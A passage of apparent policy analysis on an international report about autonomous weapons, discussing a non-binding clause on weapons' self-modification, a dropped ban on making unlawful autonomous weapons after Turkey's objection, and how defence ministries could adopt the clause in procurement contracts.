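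This helps explain how the clause survived objections from states such as Israel, China and the United States. A government can tolerate wording it dislikes in a text that creates no obligations, but may resist the same wording in a treaty. The clause's inclusion in the report is therefore good evidence that self-modification has become an accepted subject for regulation, but weak evidence that these states would agree to a binding rule.

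The report also leaves out a ban on making or acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. Turkey objected that IHL imposes no such general ban and that the paragraph would interfere with defence procurement. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations did not accept "shall" and that "should" might weaken existing duties.

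Governments can limit what their own weapons may learn without waiting until 2028. A defence ministry could put the clause into its purchasing contracts now, changing "should" to "must", defining mission parameters to include what the weapon recognises as a target, and naming the officer who may authorise a change.
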